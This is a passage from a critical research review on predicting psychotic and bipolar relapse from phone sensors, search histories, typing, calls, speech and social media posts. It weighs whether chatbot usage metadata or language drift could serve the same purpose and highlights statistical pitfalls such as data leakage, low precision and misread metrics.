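The clearest sign of relapse that Zhou and colleagues found was a shift to days with almost no phone sensor activity. They saw unusual patterns around 11 of the 24 relapses with enough data, and most of these were shifts of this kind. They suspect that patients had switched their phones off. In the relapses without such a shift, no single measure changed notably.

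When a phone recorded nothing for an hour, Adler and colleagues filled the gap with average values. This made a silent phone look more ordinary, so they would have had trouble detecting silence as a signal. Zhou and colleagues filled gaps with zeros instead. For a chatbot provider, the nearest equivalent of a silent phone is a user who stops writing.

Other signals were hard to interpret even with clinical notes. Before all three relapses of one man in CrossCheck, his phone recorded longer sleep, yet the notes on one relapse record difficulty sleeping and those on another record that he was barely sleeping. The app estimated sleep partly from movement and screen use, so it may have counted lying still as sleep. Another patient's phone detected more conversations before each of her relapses, although, according to the notes on one of them, she had mostly stopped talking. The microphone could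 have picked up other people. Adler and colleagues present the notes as support for their method, but these two cases suggest that the sensors sometimes registered a real change whose meaning was the opposite of what it seemed. Gaps between a chatbot user's messages could be misread in the same way.

The study would also be difficult to repeat today. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023) point out in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19* that phone manufacturers have since changed their data access rules, so researchers can no longer collect the same information.

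### Why random splits inflate the results

In an earlier CrossCheck analysis, Wang and colleagues reported an F2 of 0.28 using random k-fold cross-validation, a standard way of testing a model on limited data. The researcher shuffles the samples into k groups, then tests the model on each group after training it on all the others. This works well if the samples are independent, but successive weeks of data from the same person are related.

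If each sample covers four weeks and the window moves forward one week at a time, neighboring samples share three of their four weeks. If both come from the month before a relapse, they also share the same label. A random split will often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, so the model can score well by matching test samples to near-copies from the training set, without learning anything about relapse in general.

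Random splitting also lets a model train on data that would not exist yet when it had to make a prediction. It may learn from a patient's October data and then "predict" that patient's relapse the previous June. Ghelfi and colleagues note that it is more realistic to train on all patients but one, then move through the remaining patient's record in chronological order. Lamichhane's and Zhou's teams both did this.

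The difference can be large. *Patient-independent Schizophrenia Relapse Prediction Using Mobile Sensor based Daily Behavioral Rhythm Changes* (2021) tested several models on CrossCheck in the stricter way, and the best had an F2 of only 0.083. Leakage may not explain the whole drop from 0.28, because the two studies also used different models and measures. Later models made up much of the drop under strict testing. But a relapse model that has done well only on a random split may still fail on new patients, and every chatbot user would be new to the model.

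### The Athens smartwatch studies

The e-Prevention project in Athens gave patients a smartwatch that recorded movement, heart rate and sleep. According to *E-Prevention*, the project had recruited 24 people by the time of its relapse analysis, but only ten had usable data. Four of the ten had bipolar disorder, and the others had psychotic disorders. The project's best model reached an AUROC of 0.78.

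In *Relapse prediction using wearable data through convolutional autoencoders and clustering*, Yan, Speed and Taylor (2025) used a public version of the data, with 2,699 days from ten patients. They trained a separate model for each patient and tried eight combinations of sleeping and waking data. The best used only sleep data and had an AUROC of 0.63. This is discouraging for a chatbot provider, since users send no messages while they sleep.

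Yan and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.72. This measure summarizes precision across all cutoffs, and random guessing would score the share of relapse days in the test set, which was 300 of 544, or 0.55. Outside the test set, patients spend far less of their time in relapse, so the model's precision would be much lower. The labels also mix psychotic and non-psychotic relapses, so in a patient with bipolar disorder the model may have detected depression. The model classified each day as relapse or non-relapse, which is closer to recognizing an episode than to forecasting one.

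The best figures in the review come from a third study in the same project, in which Tsakmaki and colleagues used heart rate variability in seven patients and reported a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.98. It is odd that one project produced both these near-perfect scores and an AUROC of 0.63. Tsakmaki's team repeatedly split the data into 80% for training and 20% for testing. If they assigned days or shorter segments at random, the model would have been trained on data from just before and just after many of the moments it was tested on.

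The researchers also tested the model on 30 people from outside the project, the only external validation in the review. Recall fell to 0.85 and precision to 0.76, so the share of flags that were false rose from about one in 43 to about one in four. These would still be excellent results, but precision depends on how common relapse was in the outside sample, and nobody has repeated the test. Ghelfi and colleagues conclude that personalized models show the most promise, and this study of seven people is the strongest evidence for that. *Digital and Immersive Technologies for Rehabilitation in Complex Psychosis* (2026) warns against treating this kind of monitoring as a validated early-warning system.

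### Studies that counted unusual days

Ghelfi and colleagues included ten studies. They excluded studies that used only traditional statistics, which is probably why they left out several well-known anomaly detection studies. Those studies look for days that are statistically unusual for the patient, without first training a model on examples of relapse.

Barnett and colleagues followed 15 patients for three months and found that anomalies were 71% more frequent in the two weeks before a relapse. There were very few relapses. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* (2024) counts three, while Zhou and colleagues say that five patients relapsed. Henson and colleagues later analyzed 63 patients and reported a positive predictive value of 60%, far above anything in CrossCheck. But Lamichhane and colleagues point out that this study classified patients by whether they had relapsed.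 It did not predict when a relapse would come, so a clinician could not have used it as a warning.

Cohen and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 76 patients and 56 healthy volunteers in Boston, Bangalore and Bhopal. Twenty patients relapsed, three of them twice, for a total of 23 relapses. Anomalies were 2.12 times as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times. The researchers set a strict cutoff, which produced 188 anomalies, but only 13 of them (6.9%) came in the month before a relapse. Even if each of the 13 had come before a different relapse, the system would have missed 10 relapses. Some of the false alarms came from the healthy volunteers, who could not relapse, so precision among patients alone would have been somewhat higher.

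Nine of the 13 correct anomalies came from Boston, and only one came from Bhopal. In Bangalore, the rate of anomalies before a relapse was almost the same as at other times. A statistical test found no significant difference between the sites, so the researchers suggest that their method may capture features of psychosis that hold across cultures. However, with so few events, the test could have missed a large difference.

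### Asking patients instead

Since long before smartphones, clinicians have watched for early warning signs of relapse by having patients or staff regularly fill in a questionnaire about anxiety, low mood, poor sleep, trouble concentrating and mild psychotic symptoms. In *Systematic review of early warning signs of relapse*, Gleeson, McGuckian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 studies with 6,903 participants and pooled the results of those that gave enough detail. Sensitivity was 71%, specificity was 64% and the area under the curve was 0.72. They describe this as progress, but an earlier review had found a median sensitivity of 61% and specificity of 81%, which is arguably better overall.

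These different methods can be compared by dividing the share of pre-relapse periods that each one flags by the share of other periods it flags. This ratio is the factor by which a flag raises the odds of relapse. It is about 2.0 for the early warning signs (71% against 36%), 2.1 for both Adler's and Cohen's models, and 1.7 for the weekly model of Lamichhane and colleagues. The combined CrossCheck model has the highest ratio, 2.9. The comparison is rough because some studies classified days and others classified weeks or whole patients, but a flag from most of these methods roughly doubles the odds. If 3.7% of weeks in a group precede a relapse, doubling the odds raises the probability to about 7%.

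Phone sensors have not clearly outperformed questionnaires, but they may leave fewer gaps in the data. In Cohen's study, patients and volunteers completed 28.5% of the surveys, while their phones delivered 57.4% of the expected sensor data. The researchers also found that a model based on survey answers and demographic details did worse than anomaly detection. The two sources may work best together. Researchers in the CONNECT study, described in *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing* (2026), are developing an algorithm that uses both.

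### Whether the false alarms are really false

Defenders of these models can reply that the definition of relapse is too narrow. A patient may get worse for two weeks and recover without being admitted. The data would then show no relapse, and an alarm during those weeks would be counted as false. Some evidence supports this argument. In the Facebook study, researchers checked the medical charts of patients whose alarms had been counted as false, and according to Ghelfi and colleagues, many of those alarms corresponded to real clinical deterioration.

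In the CrossCheck example above, the model raised 446 false alarms in 1,000 patient-weeks. If a fifth of those alarms marked a real deterioration, the share of useful flags would rise from 6% to about 25%.

But checking only the flagged periods can't show whether the false alarms detected deterioration better than chance. CrossCheck patients had recently needed hospital or crisis care, and many probably had bad weeks throughout the year. If a fifth of the unflagged weeks also contained a deterioration, the false alarms would be no more informative than randomly chosen weeks. A reviewer who knows that a model raised an alarm may also look harder for a reason. In a fairer test, clinicians would read the charts for both flagged and unflagged weeks without knowing which were which.

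## Studies of search, phone and typing records

Records of searches, typing, calls and texts are closer to chatbot usage metadata than sensor readings are, because they show when people use a device, how often and how much. The researchers were not studying chatbots, however, so these records are only an analogy.

### Search histories before a psychotic relapse

Birnbaum, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *Utilizing Machine Learning on Internet Search Activity to Support the Diagnostic Process*, analyzed the Google histories of 42 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 74 healthy volunteers, all aged 15 to 35. At a single visit, each participant requested their archive through Takeout, Google's service for downloading one's own data. The archives held 32,733 timestamped searches. Participants had made these searches before joining the study, so being watched could not have changed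 their behavior. Takeout omits searches made while signed out.

The researchers summarized each four-week period of searches as 123 numbers. Fifty-one were the shares of words in categories such as anger or health. The other 72 measured only timing and quantity. Of these, 48 measured the number and length of searches in each hour of the day, 16 measured the same for successive four-day blocks, and the rest were totals, averages and measures of variability or trend.

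One model distinguished patients from volunteers with an AUROC of 0.74, using the four weeks before each patient's first psychiatric admission and a random four weeks from each volunteer. The relapse model used only patients' data. It compared the four weeks before a relapse admission (ill periods) with the four weeks after discharge (well periods), using 42 ill periods and 51 well periods from 38 people. The two best versions both had an AUROC of 0.71. One detected 26% of the ill periods and wrongly flagged 8% of the well ones; the other detected 53% and wrongly flagged 25%.

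A flag therefore raised the odds of relapse about 3.3 times in the first version and 2.1 times in the second, similar to the sensor models. Precision was as high as 77% and 63% only because nearly half of the periods were periods of illness. If 3.7% of periods came before a relapse, as in CrossCheck, precision would be about 11% and 8%. *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* describes the predictive power as "some, but not strong", which seems fair.

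The choice of well periods also complicates the results. Patients used fewer health-related words before a relapse than in well periods, but some of this difference could come from a rise after discharge, when people may look up their medication or next appointment. The paper also doesn't mention keeping all of a patient's periods in the same test group, so the model may have been tested on patients whose data was also used to train it.

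Shorter queries were the most important sign of relapse in the first version of the model, but the second version relied on different features. The researchers chose to describe the first version because its features made more clinical sense, so the evidence for shorter queries is weaker than it looks.

The evidence on search volume is contradictory. Birnbaum and colleagues write that patients searched less as an admission approached, but they report averages of 168 searches in the four weeks before admission and 97 in the four weeks after discharge. A few very heavy searchers may have raised the first average, which had a standard deviation of 250. Timing may also matter, because in their model, relapse was associated with fewer searches two to three weeks before admission but more in the last four days.

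None of the 20 most important features in the relapse model concerned the time of day, but several did in the model that compared patients with healthy volunteers. Patients nearing their first admission made fewer searches between 2 and 3 a.m. than the volunteers, not more as one might expect. Patients also searched less overall, and some of the volunteers were recruited through a university, so the difference may reflect students' habits more than psychosis.

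The same group also looked for emerging illness in 405,523 searches from 105 people (Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues, 2020, *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity*). Studies that link a person's searches to their health are still rare, according to *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*.

### Typing

BiAffect is a replacement phone keyboard from the University of Illinois that records when people press keys and how often they use backspace and autocorrect, but not which letters they type. For *Predicting Mood Disturbance Severity with Mobile Phone Keystroke Metadata* (2018), Zulueta, Piscitello and colleagues gave people with bipolar disorder phones with this keyboard for eight weeks. Staff interviewed them every week to score their symptoms. The analysis covers only the nine of 19 enrolled people who typed in at least four of the weeks.

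| Measure over the week before the interview | With more severe depression | With more severe mania |
|---|---|---|
| Time between keystrokes | Longer | No clear link |
| Autocorrect rate | Higher | No clear link |
| Backspace rate | No clear link | Lower |
| Number of typing sessions | Higher | No clear link |
| Length of typing sessions | No clear link | No clear link |
| Similarity to the person's usual daily pattern | No clear link | No clear link |
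| Phone movement while typing | Higher | Higher |

Session count and typing speed, which a chatbot company might hope to use to detect mania, were thus associated only with depression. The researchers had expected daily patterns to change with both mania and depression, because both disturb sleep. They counted each person's keypresses in each hour of the day, then calculated how closely each week's distribution matched that of the whole study (the cosine of the angle between the two sets of 24 numbers). Less typical weeks were not associated with worse symptoms.

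The links to mania may be missing because participants had little mania to detect. Scores on the Young Mania Rating Scale averaged 5.6, and BipoSense counted anyone scoring up to 12 as well enough to enroll, so most weeks were probably not manic. The reference pattern also included any weeks when the person was ill, which would have made those weeks look more typical.

Backspacing less is the one typing habit associated with mania, but a later study found the opposite. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates and Their Associations With Symptoms*, sorted 128 adults into groups with low, medium and high backspace rates. The high group had higher mania ratings than the low group, while the medium group had higher depression ratings. However, the high group had only nine people, six of whom had depression without bipolar disorder, and mania ratings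 were very low throughout the study. Liu and colleagues compared different people with one another, while Zulueta and colleagues followed the same people from week to week. Both findings could be true, since someone who always corrects a lot may differ from someone who starts correcting less, but a provider could not build a mania detector on them.

Other BiAffect results also concern depression or lasting traits. In a small study described in *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, unstable typing speed predicted later depression but not mania. *Assessment of cognitive function in bipolar disorder with passive smartphone keystroke metadata* found more irregular typing in 18 people with bipolar disorder than in 12 people without it. The cognitive problems it investigated persist between episodes, so irregular typing may be a sign of the disorder rather than of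 a coming episode.

A chatbot provider normally receives the finished message, not the keystrokes that produced it. It could log keystrokes in its app, but that would record text that users had decided not to send, or at least the fact that they had deleted it.

### Calls, texts and screen time

Calls and texts are more clearly associated with mania. In one cohort covered by *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder*, patients with manic symptoms made and received more calls and sent more texts. Duration was less informative, since longer calls were associated with manic states in one cohort and with depressive symptoms in another. Patients also kept their screens on longer when depressed.

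*Behavioral and Self-reported Data Collected From Smartphones* followed 51 patients for an average of 208 days and found that they made fewer calls when depressed. In manic or mixed states, they made more calls than they received. The balance of outgoing and incoming calls has no real equivalent in chatbot use, because the user starts nearly every conversation.

*Using Smartphones to Monitor Bipolar Disorder Symptoms*, a pilot study of 13 patients, distinguished differences between patients from changes within each patient. Patients with more severe mania overall made more calls, but the number of calls did not predict when a patient's mania would get worse. Amount of phone use and call length were not related to either overall severity or worsening. The distinction matters for monitoring against a personal baseline, which can only detect changes within a person.

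Better evidence on such changes comes from BipoSense, the year-long German phone study. According to *Investigating behavioral inertia in passively sensed smartphone parameters to differentiate affective episodes*, patients had more total screen time in the first week of a manic or hypomanic episode than in stable periods, and they switched their screens on more often in the second week. They made more calls and called more people only from the third week. The analysis averaged each measure over 14 days, so it would have been slow to show a sudden change. Even so, the increase in calls seems to come too late for an early warning.

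In *Early warning signals of bipolar relapse*, Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues tested whether critical slowing down, an idea from the study of ecosystems and climate, could give advance warning of episodes. A system approaching a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances, so each day should resemble the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation) and swings away from the average should become larger (higher variance). The researchers calculated autocorrelation, variance and simple averages over 14-day windows of BipoSense data, then compared each of the two weeks before an episode with stable periods.

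*Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* reports that no single measure robustly predicted episodes. Only two measures of phone use, missed incoming calls and unanswered outgoing calls, distinguished the weeks before mania from stable weeks, and neither can occur with a chatbot. Five measures, including screen time, differed before depression. Combining measures into broader scores for activity, communication and sleep worked better than using them singly, but even the best predictors fell short of the accuracy the researchers had set in advance as clinically useful.

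*Predicting depressive and manic episodes in patients with bipolar disorder* (Ludwig, Bittendorf and colleagues, 2025) used control charts to analyze the same patients and found that none of the call measures distinguished manic episodes from stable periods, even after the episodes had begun. Both analyses could have missed a modest effect because the patients had only 20 manic or hypomanic episodes, which came from 11 people. Most other studies would be even less likely to find one. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 65 smartphone studies and found a median sample of 52 participants and a median length of eight weeks.

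People seem to communicate less in psychosis. The number of texts fell before relapse in CrossCheck, and Ghelfi and colleagues report that patients spent less time on outgoing calls.

### Which signals might carry over to chatbots

The table lists the closest evidence for each signal in a chatbot's usage metadata. All of it comes from other devices and services, except the evidence on night use in depression.

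| Signal | Mania | Depression | Before a psychotic relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night use | Should rise as sleep shortens, but typing patterns showed no link | Higher | No time of day stood out in searches |
| Session length | Screen time up in the first week; typing sessions no longer | Screen time up in one cohort | Less time on outgoing calls |
| Session count | Screen switched on more often in the second week; no more typing sessions | More typing sessions, but screen switched on less often late in episodes | No direct evidence |
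| Message volume | More calls and texts | Fewer calls and texts | Fewer texts; searches unclear |
| Gaps | No clear evidence | Phone idle for less time late in episodes | Silent phones in some patients |

There is a good clinical reason to track night use, but shift work, travel, insomnia and a new baby also produce messages at 3 a.m. A provider could rule out some of these by measuring the longest silence in each 24 hours instead of counting late messages. If a user's longest silence moves from 11 p.m.–7 a.m. to 10 a.m.–6 p.m., the person has probably started working nights or traveled to a distant time zone. If it shrinks from eight hours to three and a half for a week, the person is probably sleeping less. This measure still would not distinguish mania from insomnia or a new baby, and it only works for people who write late at night and early in the morning on most days.

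Session length is probably the weakest signal. Its direction is inconsistent, and the measured length depends on how a company defines a session. Zulueta and colleagues ended a session after five seconds without a keypress, so their sessions averaged about 20 seconds. A chatbot company might allow half an hour of inactivity, which could merge many such sessions into one. Deadlines also lengthen sessions, as do AI agents that work on a task for hours while the user may be asleep.

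Session count could be a useful signal because distractible people might start many conversations and drop them. The screen data partly support this, but in the typing data, more sessions were associated with depression. A person checking a recipe while cooking or a student working through a problem set would also start many conversations. A provider would therefore need to check whether people abandoned their conversations, not just count how many they started.

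Message volume has the most direct evidence as a sign of mania, though that evidence comes from calls and texts to other people. Someone in a manic episode might talk to a chatbot more because they are more talkative, or less because they are out with friends. A deadline, a new job or a breakup can also increase volume. Volume may fall before a psychotic relapse, so a detector for both conditions would have to flag both increases and decreases. If ordinary rises and falls were equally common, this would double the number of false alarms. Message length may also change in either direction, since pressured speech should make messages longer, but queries became shorter before relapse in the search study. Switching from a laptop to a phone also makes messages shorter.

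Gaps are hard to use even though silence was the clearest sign in CrossCheck. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* suggests treating missing data as a possible signal, partly because the team's own patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder were more likely to recharge devices and answer questionnaires when their symptoms were minimal. But those patients had agreed to take part in a study, while a chatbot user is free to leave at any time. A holiday, a canceled subscription or a switch to a competitor looks the same as withdrawal. A gap could also start only when the user is admitted to hospital, too late for a warning to prevent the admission. The chatbot also can't check on a user who has stopped opening the app.

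Product changes can also affect all five signals. A new voice mode or a higher message limit can change usage suddenly, and a person who gradually finds more uses for a chatbot will eventually exceed a baseline set months earlier. The provider could subtract the typical change across all users from each person's change, but this would work poorly for a feature that reached only some accounts or that heavy users adopted much faster than others.

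## Measuring change in a person's language

Clinicians recognize disorganized thought and delusions largely from what patients say, so the words people write to a chatbot may reveal more than the timing of their messages. To measure how a person's language changes, a program first has to turn those words into numbers. Most of the research used recorded speech, so the results may not apply to typed chat.

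### How the measures work

The most studied measure, coherence, is an estimate of how closely each sentence relates in meaning to the one before it. Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, calculated it from interview transcripts as follows:

1. Split the text into phrases and reduce each word to its root form.
2. Replace each word with a vector, a list of 300 to 400 numbers. Words that tend to occur in the same texts have similar vectors.
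3. Average the vectors of all the words in a phrase to get one vector for the phrase.
4. Compare each phrase with the next by the cosine of the angle between their vectors: cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a||b|). This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the phrases are unrelated.
5. Summarize the results, for example by their mean or their minimum. The minimum marks the most abrupt jump in the text.

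Newer studies often take their vectors from language models, which adjust each word's vector to its context.

In an invented example, a user writes two messages of six sentences each, which gives five similarities per message.

| | Similarity of successive sentences | Mean | Minimum | Below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical earlier message | 0.62, 0.55, 0.58, 0.49, 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0 of 5 |
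| Recent message | 0.60, 0.57, 0.12, 0.59, 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1 of 5 |

The last column is a simple topic-switch rate. One message is too little to go on, because the 0.12 may only mean that the user broke off to ask what to cook for dinner, so a provider would average over a longer window. Suppose the user's weekly mean was 0.56 over the past two months, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and this week's is 0.50. The drift is (0.50 − 0.56)/0.03 = −2, or two standard deviations below the user's baseline. The provider could track these weekly values on a control chart.

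The minimum also depends on how much a person writes. If 5% of someone's ordinary sentence pairs fall below 0.2, a text with 10 pairs has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a text with 60 pairs has a 95% chance. Someone who became more talkative would therefore seem less coherent even if nothing else had changed.

Other measures don't depend on similarity. Word-category software calculates the share of words that belong to categories such as anger, death or work. Sentence complexity can mean how deeply clauses are nested. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts each next word, so it rises when text becomes less predictable.

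### Whether similarity measures coherence

Bedi and colleagues checked their coherence measure by shuffling sentences in chapters of six classic books, including *Moby Dick*. The more sentences they moved, the lower the score.

Later evidence gives less support for using semantic similarity to measure coherence. In *Reduced linguistic coherence in psychosis defies semantic similarity accounts*, He, Grodzki and colleagues (2026) found that scrambling the words of a simple sentence about a fox raised the average similarity between neighboring words from 0.160 to 0.194. They then tested 131 measures on 4,800 English, 1,002 Danish and 500 Chinese texts that people had rated for coherence. Only six measures tracked the ratings consistently in all three languages, and nearly all of those correlations were weaker than 0.3. The six included average similarity between sentences but not between words.

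The direction of change is also uncertain. He and colleagues cite several studies in which similarity was higher in patients than in healthy people, although researchers had long assumed that it falls in psychosis. Repetition may be one reason. *Modeling Incoherent Discourse in Non-Affective Psychosis* gives an example of a patient's speech that is full of connecting words such as "when", "then" and "therefore" but makes little sense as a whole. The patient keeps returning to the words "joy" and "tension", so a similarity measure might well rate the passage as coherent.

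### Speech studies in psychosis

Bedi and colleagues held interviews of about an hour with 34 young people at high risk of psychosis, then followed them for up to two and a half years. Five developed psychosis between 3 and 16 months after the interview. The researchers reported that speech alone predicted who would become ill with 100% accuracy, compared with 79% for clinical ratings. Because only five of the 34 became ill, predicting that nobody would become ill would have been 85% accurate.

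The 100% accuracy can't be a true test result. The researchers plotted each person as a point in three dimensions: minimum coherence, longest phrase, and use of words such as "which". They drew the smallest solid that enclosed everyone who had stayed well, and classified anyone outside it as likely to develop psychosis. They describe testing this by leaving out one person at a time. But such a solid has at least four corners, each of them a person who stayed well. Leaving out any of these people shrinks the solid, so that person falls outside it and is wrongly flagged. The procedure they describe could therefore have classified at most 30 of the 34 people correctly, or 88%.

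Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018), in *Language Disturbance as a Predictor of Psychosis Onset in Youth*, applied similar methods to transcripts from another high-risk group. The review *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing* reports 79% accuracy for this study. The study only partly replicated the earlier work, because the useful grammatical feature this time was possessive pronouns. The same review reports 90% accuracy for a study by Rezaii and colleagues, in which the warning signs were speech with little content and more words about voices and sounds.

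Predicting relapse from speech is a newer idea. Dalal, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical psychopathology-based early relapse prediction model using speech and language in psychosis*, recorded 68 patients describing pictures for three minutes during a first episode. Twelve relapsed within a year. A model that used speech explained 27% of the variation in who relapsed and did clearly better than one based on sex, education, cannabis use and daily functioning. Simpler clause structure was the strongest predictor. The researchers left out semantic similarity because it tracked how sparse speech was, which did not differ between patients who relapsed and those who didn't. One of the three predictors was a clinician's rating of disorganized speech, which a chatbot provider would not have. The researchers recorded each patient only once, so the model could estimate who was at higher risk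 over the year but not when a relapse would start.

Measuring language drift requires repeated measurements of the same person. Just, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in speech reflect changes in psychotic symptom severity*, interviewed 95 German-speaking patients about their emotions and had follow-up recordings from 65 of them six months later. Changes in the amount of speech, variety of vocabulary, semantic similarity and connectedness were most closely related to changes in symptoms. This is the best evidence here for using a personal baseline, but the combined measures tracked overall severity and negative symptoms, such as social withdrawal and blunted emotion, more than delusions. With only two recordings six months apart, the study can't show whether speech changes before symptoms do.

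Just and colleagues describe two earlier studies of change with opposite results. In one, similarity between words rose in patients whose negative symptoms got worse, while in the other, more negative symptoms went with lower similarity between neighboring sentences. Because the studies used different measures, they could both be right, but a provider would need to know which measure to use and whether to watch for a rise or a fall.

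*Natural Language Processing markers in first episode psychosis* tested twelve language measures on 54 people and found that the measures separated patients from healthy people better when participants described pictures or retold a story than when they spoke freely. Free speech is the closest of the three tasks to an ordinary chatbot conversation.

Work with large language models is at an early stage. In the study by He and colleagues, perplexity from one such model had the strongest of the consistent correlations, at −0.358 for English texts. Ghelfi and colleagues cite two studies from 2025. One used a language model to detect loose associations in synthetic speech, and the other combined perplexity with semantic distance. Ghelfi and colleagues recommend that future relapse research use large language models.

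### Voice and mania

The strongest language results for mania come from the sound of the voice. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* describes studies by Ji, Faurholt-Jepsen, Karam and their colleagues that used features such as pitch and timing to recognize patients' current mood.

| Study | Patients | Recordings | AUROC, mania | AUROC, depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
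| Ji and colleagues | 93 inpatients | Spoken journal entries | 0.903 | 0.861 |
| Faurholt-Jepsen and colleagues | 28 outpatients | Phone calls | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Karam and colleagues | 6 outpatients | Weekly calls with a clinic | 0.81 | 0.67 |

These figures are for recognizing an episode, not forecasting one, and inpatients probably have especially pronounced symptoms. Results may also depend on knowing the speaker, as in the study of 21 inpatients mentioned earlier. Another study found that mania's links to vocal volume, pitch and clarity differed between men and women.

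Many chatbots have voice modes, so a provider could measure the same features if it analyzed the audio and not just a transcript. It could also detect whether the user keeps talking over the chatbot's replies, a possible sign of pressured speech. None of the three studies recorded people talking to a chatbot, and people may speak differently to one. A new microphone or a noisy room could also change the measurements.

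### Facebook posts before a relapse

Social media posts are closer to chat because people type them in daily life. Birnbaum, Ernala and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders*, analyzed 52,815 Facebook posts by 51 patients, all of whom had relapsed at least once. They compared the month before each relapse admission with all other months, which they called healthy. They trained a model on the healthy months and used it to flag months that didn't fit the pattern.

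The published results are a sensitivity of 0.38, a specificity of 0.71 and a precision of 0.66, and these are easy to misread. If p is the share of positive cases in the test, then

precision = 0.38p / (0.38p + 0.29(1 − p)).

Setting this to 0.66 gives p ≈ 0.60, so about 60% of the test months were counted as positive cases. The test contained 49 relapse months (40%) and 72 healthy ones (60%), so the researchers must have counted the healthy months as positive. The table treats relapse as the event to detect, using counts calculated from the published rates.

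| | Relapse month | Healthy month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Not flagged | 14 | 27 | 41 |
| Total | 49 | 72 | 121 |

Sensitivity was therefore 71% and specificity 38%. Precision was 44%, compared with 40% if every month had been flagged. A flag multiplied the odds of relapse by about 1.14, while a flag from most of the phone sensor models roughly doubled them. In the patients' full records, only 49 of 768 months preceded a relapse, so precision at the same error rates would be about 7%.

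Later reviews have repeated the misreading. Ghelfi and colleagues give a specificity range whose lower end, 0.71, is actually a sensitivity. *Use of Social Media Data to Diagnose and Monitor Psychotic Disorders* reports a sensitivity of 90% for another version of the model and presents it as an example of a tool that could help doctors detect relapse earlier. The 90% is actually the share of healthy periods that this version correctly identified. It caught only 4% of relapses, or about two of the 49.

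The researchers argue that many of the false alarms were real deteriorations. They found medical records for 20 of the 45 months counted as false alarms, and in 18 of those 20 the records described psychotic symptoms. However, patients are more likely to see a clinician when they are unwell, so the months with records may have been worse than the rest.

Before a relapse, patients used about twice as many swear words and words about death, and fewer about work, friends and health. These changes make clinical sense, but they are hard to detect in one person. Swear words rose from 0.17% to 0.34% of all words. For this rise to equal two standard deviations of chance variation, a person would have to write about 2,400 words in the month (4/0.0017), and more if swear words come in bursts. Patients averaged 35 posts in the month before a relapse, so their posts would have to average nearly 70 words.

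Posts between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. also rose, from 4.5 to 12.1, but morning posts rose even more, from 4.1 to 21.9, so patients were not simply shifting their activity into the night. The increase in volume is itself uncertain, because a few very active users can change the result. These figures compare relapse months with a random sample of healthy months, and across the full dataset, healthy months had about twice as many posts as relapse months.

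### Moving a model to another platform

Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Platform Detection of Psychiatric Hospitalization via Social Media Data*, tested whether a model trained on one social network works on another. They collected Facebook, Twitter and Instagram data from 141 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder and 127 healthy volunteers. They used data from the six months before patients' latest psychiatric admission and from a random six months for volunteers.

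The average AUROC was 0.749 when training and test data came from the same platform, but 0.533, barely better than guessing, when they came from different platforms. (Averaging the paper's figures for the individual platforms gives slightly higher values, 0.78 and 0.55, but a similar drop.) The models relied on different features on each platform. Among people who used all three platforms, one person's data from two platforms was generally no more alike than data from two different people on the same platform.

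The models were distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers, so even 0.749 is not evidence that they could detect a coming relapse. They may have relied on lasting effects of the illness, or on differences between the groups that had nothing to do with it. For example, 63% of the patients were men, against 30% of the volunteers. The readability of the text was one of the most important features on both Facebook and Instagram, and it could also depend on education.

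The drop between platforms is the more important finding for a chatbot provider, because chatbot messages probably differ from Facebook posts at least as much as Instagram captions do. Chatbot messages have no audience of friends, and people often write them to get a task done.

### Simulated conversations with chatbots

*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) examines how delusion-related language develops over long conversations between chatbots and simulated users. The researchers identified 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in Reddit forums on topics such as paranoia, hallucinations and feelings of unreality, and matched them with people from forums on topics such as cooking and engineering. They gave a language model five of a person's posts and had it imitate that person in conversation with a chatbot. They generated 3,500 conversations of 34 turns each,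 using GPT-5, Llama-8B and Qwen-8B as the chatbots.

They measured the language with DelusionScore, a classifier they trained on 1,500 posts from each set of forums, which gives a score from 0 to 1. With GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 per turn for simulated users based on the first set and fell by 0.013 for those based on the second. The results for the other two chatbots were similar. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the user's current score at each turn, the rise became a fall of 0.019 per turn.

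The study shows that a program can follow a trend within a conversation and that a chatbot can use the score to change its replies. But both sides of each conversation were language models, so no person's beliefs changed. The model playing the user may have exaggerated its character or echoed the chatbot. The researchers describe the conversations as stress tests.

It is also unclear how much the score reflects delusion rather than topic. The training labels came from the forums where people had posted, and two human annotators agreed with those labels for only 80 of 100 posts. One of the forums was about excessive daydreaming, and others were about depersonalization, the feeling of being detached from oneself, which is not a delusion. Scores also rose in conversations about stories and characters, climate change and astrology. A provider that used such a score might flag someone writing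 a novel.

### From speech and posts to typed chat

None of these studies measured language drift in real people's chatbot conversations. The closest is the depression study by Sehgal and colleagues. Its model used the words people had typed to ChatGPT and was too weak for screening.

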